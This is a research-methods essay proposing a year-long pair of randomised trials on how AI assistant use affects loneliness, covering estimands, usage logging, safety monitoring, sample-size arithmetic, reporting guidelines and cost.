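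In a pragmatic trial, it is better to test the product as the company updates it, and to define the estimand that way. Updates don't bias the overall comparison, since both groups live through the same months, but they make changes over time hard to interpret. Suppose people given an assistant are 0.05 SD lonelier than the comparison group after three months and 0.10 SD lonelier after nine, and the company released a warmer model after six. The harm may have built up with use, or the new model may be worse.

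Staggering the start of the trial can separate these explanations. Researchers randomly assign some participants to begin in January and others in July, with a separate comparison group for each start date. If the new model arrives on 1 July, the January group uses the old model for its first six months and the July group uses the new one. Researchers can then compare the two models' effects after the same length of use, although the season and the news will also differ.

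Researchers also need to record the date and model name of each conversation, where the product supplies them, and whether memory was on. Since a company can alter a model without changing its name, it would be wise to send the product the same test messages every week and score the replies for traits such as warmth and flattery. A sudden jump in the scores would indicate when an unannounced update took place.

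Abrupt changes to an app can serve as natural experiments because their timing doesn't depend on users' moods. The best evidence so far comes from the companion app Replika, which removed erotic role-play in February 2023. De Freitas and colleagues studied the aftermath in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else, and those who felt this way were more likely to mourn it. This is good evidence of attachment, but it concerns the loss of an intimate feature, so it is weak evidence about people who use an assistant for tasks such as spreadsheets.

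General-purpose assistants have had similar shocks. OpenAI released an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. A panel that was already surveying people every day could have compared ChatGPT users with users of other assistants before, during and after those days. Surveys four months apart would have missed the episode. A panel with less frequent surveys would be better suited to a longer-lasting change, such as OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August. But that change made the news, and users who had read that their assistant had lost its personality might have reported feeling worse for that reason alone.

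## A worked protocol for a year-long trial

The main studies described so far differ in what they asked of people, and therefore in what they can estimate.

| Study | Required use | Topics | Comparison group | Length | Adherence measure | Last survey | Estimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and OpenAI | Five minutes a day | Assigned to about two thirds | Other modes and topics | 28 days | Usage logs | Day 28 | Effect of mode and topic on daily users |
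| UK AI Security Institute | One session every weekday | Menu within an assigned subject | Colder versions | Four weeks | Attendance | End of week 4 | Effect of warmth on people who chat every weekday |
| Replika and word games | Ten minutes a day | Not assigned | Word games | 21 days | Screenshots | Four weeks after the end | Effect of assigning Replika instead of games |
| French trial | One conversation a day, requested | Personal life | Usual habits | 28 days | Participants' own count | About day 28 | Effect of the daily request |
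| Stanford trial | None; asked to stop | Own | One-day break | 14 days | Browser extension, account history, self-report | Two weeks after the break | Effect of a 14-day break instead of one day |
| Facebook and Instagram | None; asked to stop | Own | One-week break | Six weeks | Platform records | End of the break | Effect of six weeks off instead of one |
| Mexican trial | None | Own, within a therapy app | Waiting list | Six months | App logs | Month 6 | Effect of free access |
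| 12-month panel | None | Own | None | 12 months | None | Month 12 | None; an association |

None of them combines free use of an assistant, a comparison group that uses AI much less, automatic usage records and a year of follow-up. The Mexican trial comes closest, but it tested a mental health app.

### Seven design standards

1. State the estimand before choosing the design. A free subscription, a daily request and a two-week break all change how much people use AI, but their effects may differ in size and even in direction.
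2. Let people choose their topics and how much they use the assistant. Otherwise the result describes the schedule or the topic as much as the product. ICH, which sets international standards for drug trials, makes a similar point in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019): preventing events that would happen in normal practice can make a result less applicable to it.
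3. Log use in every group, in the same way. Researchers can't tell how far the assignment changed people's use unless they know what the comparison group did.
4. Report the effect of assignment first, because it is the only comparison that randomisation protects.
5. Label any result about the amount of use people chose as an association, however many characteristics the analysis adjusts for.
6. Measure outcomes before assigning anyone. A first reading taken after a week of use may already include part of the effect.
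7. Keep surveying people after the intervention ends, to find out whether its effect depends on continued use.

Researchers may have a good reason to break the second standard, for example to learn whether a particular topic does harm. They should then present the result as the effect of that topic.

### One trial of starting and one of cutting down

A protocol that meets these standards could run two trials side by side, with the same questionnaires and staff. One would encourage light users to use an assistant more, and the other would ask heavy users to use one less. Both are needed because the effect of reducing use can't be inferred from the effect of increasing it, or vice versa.

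Researchers would invite a random sample of adults in one country by post and email, because they can lose contact with people recruited through a paid panel who then leave it. Light users have used an assistant on less than one day a week over the past three months, and heavy users on at least five days a week for six months or more. People who are in therapy or have a history of depression could join either trial.

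Half of the light users would get a year's subscription to an assistant of their choice and a monthly message with examples of everyday tasks it can help with. They would be free to ignore both. The other half would get about $20 a month in cash, the value of the subscription, and a monthly message about the study. Nobody would promise them the assistant later, so they would have no reason to wait for it.

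Half of the heavy users would limit their personal use of assistants to two days a week of their choice. Software would block assistants on the other days, but participants could override it after a short delay. The comparison group would keep to the same limit for only one week, so everyone would have to agree to the limit before being assigned to a group. Both groups would receive $20 a month whether or not they kept to the limit. This would give them equal reason to stay in the study and no financial reason to hide their use.

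A complete ban would probably have a larger effect than a limit, but many of the people who rely most on AI would refuse a year-long ban. For the same reason, the limit would not cover paid work. This exemption is a drawback because asking colleagues for help may be one of the main ways a break from AI reduces loneliness.

The PRECIS-2 scale runs from explanatory to pragmatic. The subscription trial is more pragmatic than the limit trial because ordinary users don't have software that blocks their assistant.

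### What each trial would estimate

In the subscription trial, the estimand is the difference in average loneliness after 12 months between people offered the subscription and people given cash, regardless of what either group goes on to use. In the other trial, it is the same difference between people asked to keep to the limit for a year and those asked to do so for a week.

The trial compares the two groups whatever either goes on to use, which ICH calls a treatment policy strategy. If a woman cancels her subscription in March but still answers the December survey, the cancellation is an intercurrent event and her December answer counts. If she stops answering, her answer is missing, and the analysis has to handle that separately. Researchers should ask people why they leave, since someone recorded as "lost to follow-up" may have left because the assistant was no help.

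A treatment policy strategy also suits a product that changes in ways nobody can predict. *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (EIWG, 2025), by a working group on estimands, reports that some people think this strategy can cover events that the researchers did not name, or even know about, whereas the other strategies require them to specify each event. Researchers testing an assistant should still name the events they can foresee, such as a switch to a rival product.

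Researchers should handle deaths separately because participants who die have no later loneliness score. If three in every thousand participants died during the year, there would be about 36 deaths across both trials. These would hardly affect the averages, but researchers should report the number in each group.

### Outcomes and surveys

The primary outcome would be the eight-item UCLA loneliness score at month 12. The full surveys would also cover wellbeing (WHO-5), depression (PHQ-8), working hours, and how many times people had seen or spoken to friends and relatives in the past four weeks. Heavy users would answer questions about dependence from the start, but light users would do so only if they began using an assistant regularly, so their answers could not support a randomised comparison.

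Participants should also say whom or what they last turned to for help with a few common problems, such as a form, a recipe or a worry about their health. In the Stanford trial by Zhao and colleagues, 7.7% of written answers from the 14-day group mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives. But the question was about social life in general, so some people may have asked others for help without mentioning it. Asking both groups directly would test the explanation much better.

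Knowing which group they are in may affect how participants describe their social lives, so the trial needs a second source of information. Before being assigned to a group, each participant would name one or two friends or relatives who agree to answer a short survey. These contacts would report how often they had been in touch with the participant in the past four weeks, whether the participant had asked them for help, and how lonely the participant seemed. The researchers would not tell the contacts which group the participant was in, though the participant might.

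The same friend has to answer each time, even if the friend and the participant have drifted apart, because drifting apart is one of the effects the trial is meant to detect. Some of the loneliest participants will have nobody to name. They should stay in the trial, so the friends' reports can't be the primary outcome.

| Time | Surveys and events |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before | Full survey; participants install the usage recorder and name a friend or relative |
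| Start | Short survey and first friend survey, then random assignment |
| Months 1, 3 and 9 | Short survey on loneliness, depression and recent contact |
| Month 6 | Full survey and friend survey |
| Month 12 | Full survey and friend survey, after which the subscription and the limit end |
| Month 15 | Full survey and friend survey |

Only people who complete the first two surveys would enter the trial. This limits later dropout and gives each person two starting loneliness scores, whose average is more reliable than a single score.

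### Recording use without reading conversations

Every participant would install a program that records the date and length of each session with an AI app or website. It would send the researchers weekly totals for each product, but not the text of conversations. A monthly question would cover AI use the program can't record, such as reading AI answers in search results.

Recording has to be a condition of joining. When Zhao and colleagues made it optional at their follow-up, 326 of 442 people shared their ChatGPT usage data. If a quarter of participants had no records, the researchers would have to guess how much the assignment had changed those people's use.

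Totals don't show what people talk about. The program could sort conversations into about ten categories on the participant's own device and send only monthly percentages. Even this might discourage people from discussing personal subjects, so the researchers could switch the feature on for a random fifth of participants, with their consent, and check whether that group uses assistants less than the rest.

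### Safety monitoring

The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that the protocol of a randomised trial should cover. Several concern safety: how the researchers define and assess harms, when they will change or stop a participant's treatment, who monitors the data, and what care or compensation people receive if the trial harms them.

Every survey would ask both groups the same questions about depression, hospital admissions and self-harm. If researchers relied on complaints instead, people with a new subscription might report more problems because they had a product to complain about. Questions about self-harm are acceptable only if a clinician reads the answers the same day and can call the participant. Every participant would also see crisis contacts for their area.

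An independent committee, including a psychiatrist and a statistician, would compare the groups at months 3, 6 and 9. Chan and colleagues ask protocols to state who sees interim results and who makes the final decision to stop the trial. Neither an AI company nor the research team should make that decision, since both have an interest in the outcome.

A common rule is to stop a trial early if a difference has a p-value below 0.001. In a trial this large, an average difference of about 0.055 SD at month 6 could meet that threshold. Stopping then would keep the researchers from learning whether a small effect grows or fades, which is the reason for running the trial for a year. A better rule would also require a minimum effect size, for example that average depression is at least 0.15 SD worse than in the comparison group. If the assignment changed half the participants' use, that would mean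 an effect of 0.30 SD among those people.

The committee would also examine each serious event, such as a suicide attempt, as it happens. If 12 such events occurred, 10 of them in one group, the committee should investigate but need not stop the trial, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. Detecting harms too rare to appear in a few thousand people requires much larger studies, which only a company or a health system can run.

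The trial should not stop early for benefit, because an assistant that makes people less lonely at month 3 could still weaken their friendships by month 12.

### People in crisis and minors

Neither trial should enrol people who are currently suicidal, psychotic or manic. Encouraging them to use a chatbot could be dangerous, and so could restricting one they rely on. Staff would put them in touch with help instead.

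If a participant had a crisis during the trial, a clinician would contact them, the monthly messages would stop and the limit would end at once. They could keep their subscription unless they or the clinician thought it was making things worse. The surveys would continue if they agreed, and their answers would still count in their assigned group, because leaving them out could hide harm that the trial is meant to detect.

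Both trials would be for adults only. Teenagers may respond differently, so adult results can't show that assistants are safe for them. They should have a separate trial with its own safeguards, including a parent's consent as well as the teenager's agreement. That trial should begin by asking participants to cut down their use, since persuading 14-year-olds to use a product more is hard to justify while its effects are unknown. The *SPIRIT-Children and Adolescents (SPIRIT-C) 2026 extension statement* (Baba, Smith and colleagues) provides guidance on protocols for such trials.

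### How many people the trials need

Each trial aims to detect an effect of 0.10 SD on loneliness among people whose use changes, with an 80% chance of success.

| Step | Calculation | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's use changes as intended | 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.10² | 1,570 |
| The assignment changes use in half of them | ÷ 0.50² | 6,270 |
| A quarter don't answer at month 12 | ÷ 0.75 | 8,360 |
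| The analysis adjusts for loneliness at the start | × (1 − 0.8²) | 3,010 |

The first step is to calculate how many people each arm needs to detect an effect of 0.10 SD. With *n* people in each arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) SD. The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of this, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting 0.10 equal to 2.80 × √(2/*n*) gives about 1,570 people in each arm.

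The second step adjusts the sample size for people who don't change their use. Suppose 60% of people offered the subscription use an assistant on at least three days a week, compared with 10% of the comparison group. With this 50-point difference in uptake, an effect of 0.10 SD among the people whose use changes becomes 0.05 SD in the group as a whole, and detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many participants.

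The third step adds people to make up for those who leave. A trial that loses between 5% and 6% of its participants at each of five surveys has 75% left at month 12. ICH advises that adding people for withdrawals is usually unnecessary if everyone contributes information and the expected effect already reflects events such as stopping treatment. In these trials, the second step already accounts for people who stop using the subscription, so the third adds people only to make up for missing month 12 answers.

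The last step uses participants' baseline scores. If loneliness at the start correlates with loneliness at month 12 at 0.8, it accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the final scores. The remaining 36% is noise, so the trial needs only 36% as many people as it would without the baseline scores. The French team's *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) left this gain out of its calculation. With 4,000 people per arm, the same correlation would have reduced the smallest detectable effect from about 0.06 to 0.04 SD.

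Two trials with two arms each would therefore need 12,040 people. That depends on assumptions that could easily be too optimistic:

| If instead | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Starting and final loneliness correlate at 0.7 | 4,270 |
| The difference in uptake is 30 points | 8,360 |
| The difference in uptake is 20 points | 18,800 |
| The effect is 0.05 SD among people whose use changes | 12,040 |

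Low uptake is the biggest risk. Use of the Mexican app fell steeply within two months, and many people who still rarely use AI probably don't want it. The researchers should first run a three-month pilot with 300 people in each arm, which would measure the difference in uptake to within about seven percentage points. If the difference is below 40 points, they should drop the subscription trial and spend the money on the trial with heavy users.

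The target of 0.10 SD is also questionable. It matches the Stanford result, but that came from a complete break, and two days of use a week may preserve much of an assistant's effect. In *Improving the reporting of pragmatic trials*, Zwarenstein, Treweek and colleagues (2008) ask researchers to report the source of the smallest difference that matters to decision makers if they used it to set their sample size. Nobody seems to have established that difference for assistants and loneliness, so the researchers should say that they chose 0.10 SD because an earlier trial found an effect of that size.

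### The analysis

The main analysis would be the one that Fréget and colleagues registered, applied to each trial separately:

final loneliness = α + β × (assigned group) + γ × (loneliness at the start) + other starting characteristics + error

The assigned-group variable is 1 for people offered the subscription or asked to keep to the limit for the year, and 0 for the others. The researchers would first report β, the effect of the assignment, and add Lee bounds if dropout differed between the groups. They would then divide β by the difference in uptake to get the complier effect. Last, they would report any link between days of use and loneliness, and label it an association in the heading.

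Together, the two trials could also test whether cutting down reverses the effect of starting. They would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.07 SD between the sizes of the two effects, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

### What reporting guidelines cover

Most items in the detailed reporting guidelines for drug and surgical trials apply equally well to a trial of an assistant. SPIRIT 2025 covers protocols. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items for reporting a finished trial, including harms, changes to the plan, participants' adherence, and the number of people analysed in each group. It notes that neither checklist recommends how to design, conduct or analyse a trial. A team could therefore complete both checklists honestly for a badly designed trial, such as one that requires daily conversations about gratitude and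 measures dependence a week late.

Extensions adapt CONSORT to particular kinds of trial. Zwarenstein and colleagues expand eight items for pragmatic trials, and CONSORT-AI, published by Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, adds 14 for medical AI. Both build on older versions of CONSORT, but Hopewell and colleagues recommend using the existing extensions until their developers update them. *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration* describes an extension for social and psychological interventions, which adds an item on involving the people affected. Heavy users, for example, could help decide what limit is bearable for a year.

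| Matter | What the guidelines ask for | What they leave open for assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Product version | The version used, and what changed during the trial and why | What to do when a company updates a model without announcing it |
| Comparison group | As much detail as for the treatment, and any other care received | What counts as usual use when free assistants keep improving |
| Adherence | How researchers monitored it and how far people adhered | What adherence means when people choose how much to use |
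| Recruitment | How many people the researchers approached, how many were eligible, and why others refused | How much results from willing people reveal about those who refuse to cut down |
| Harms | Definitions, methods of assessment and all harms in each group | Whether fewer calls to a friend count as a harm |
| Intercurrent events | How the estimand deals with each one | Whether a new model is an event or part of the treatment |

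ICH offers a useful model for the last of these. In a drug trial, researchers can define the treatment as drug A plus drug B "dosed as required", so changes in the dose of B are part of the treatment. Researchers testing an assistant can likewise define the treatment as the product plus any updates the company makes. Switching to a rival would still be an intercurrent event, unless the definition covers any assistant the participant chooses.

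CONSORT-AI fits assistants less well because Liu and colleagues wrote it for medical tools, such as software that reads scans. It asks researchers to analyse performance errors, but an assistant that answers every question correctly could still leave someone with fewer reasons to phone their father. It also leaves out systems that keep learning from new data, of which Liu and colleagues found no real examples in healthcare at the time. Today's assistants mostly change through new releases, so the item on versions does apply to them.

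Researchers often fail to report the AI's version, according to *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, a review of 65 trials, even though the trials covered a median of 90% of the checklist's items. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found that only 27% of the reports it reviewed gave the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's replies. Half of the reports tested off-the-shelf commercial products. A company may keep its system prompt secret, so researchers should ask for it and report any refusal.

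*Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes further standards being prepared for health research. Until a standard exists for everyday assistants, researchers should at least publish their trial's usage definitions, its dated record of model names and the test messages they used to detect unannounced changes.

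### Would it cost too much?

Surveys and usage recording might cost $200 per person, and the subscription or its cash equivalent another $240. That comes to $5.3 million for 12,040 people. Staff, software and clinicians could double the total to about $10.6 million. This is a lot for a university department, but it is less than three cents for each of the 400 million people who used ChatGPT every week in early 2025. An AI company or a government could fund the trial, provided the contract gives independent researchers control of the data and the right to publish.

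How researchers pay participants matters more than the number of surveys. Paying all the heavy users the Stanford rate of $40 a week for a year would cost $12.5 million by itself. People who care less about their assistants will be more likely to accept the cheaper limit, so the researchers have to report how many people refused it.

Money spent on changing people's use can also reduce the sample the trial needs. If better software and support raised the difference in uptake from 50 points to 80, each arm would need only about 1,180 people. But the support would make the trial less like ordinary life, and weekly calls from staff to encourage participants may themselves make participants less lonely.

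Cost is a stronger objection to running many such trials. A company can't spend a year and $10 million testing every change of tone or new feature, but it can test those with short explanatory trials and staggered releases. The long trial is needed to measure how the product as a whole affects friendships and habits, which no series of short trials can do.

### Would the model be obsolete?

By the time the results appear, companies will have replaced the models that participants used in the first month. The trial tests the product, including its updates, so this is not the serious flaw it would be in a trial of a single model.

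How quickly the results go out of date depends on the cause of the effect. If people become lonelier because they stop asking relatives and colleagues for help, a more capable model would probably have the same effect or a larger one. If the cause is one model's flattery, an update could remove it within a week. Answers to the question about where people turn for help would give some evidence on which cause is more likely.

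Researchers can also avoid much of the delay in publishing results. If half the participants start in January and half in July, the last 12-month survey takes place 18 months after the trial begins. If researchers write the analysis code in advance, they could publish the main results three months later. The main results of the 2020 Facebook and Instagram study came out more than four years after its last survey.

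But two starting dates won't show which model was better. With about 1,500 people per arm in each half, the trial could reliably detect a difference in the effect of assignment between the halves only if it were at least about 0.10 SD, twice the overall effect the trial is designed to detect. A trial that recruited a new group every year, with the same questionnaires and the same definition of regular use, could follow the effect across generations of models.

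The objection is strongest if assistants take on new kinds of tasks. An assistant that arranges dinners with friends, or answers their messages on a user's behalf, could affect friendships in ways that a product used mainly for advice and writing does not. Results from the older product would then be a poor guide to the newer one's effects, and a count of messages exchanged with friends would no longer measure contact between people.
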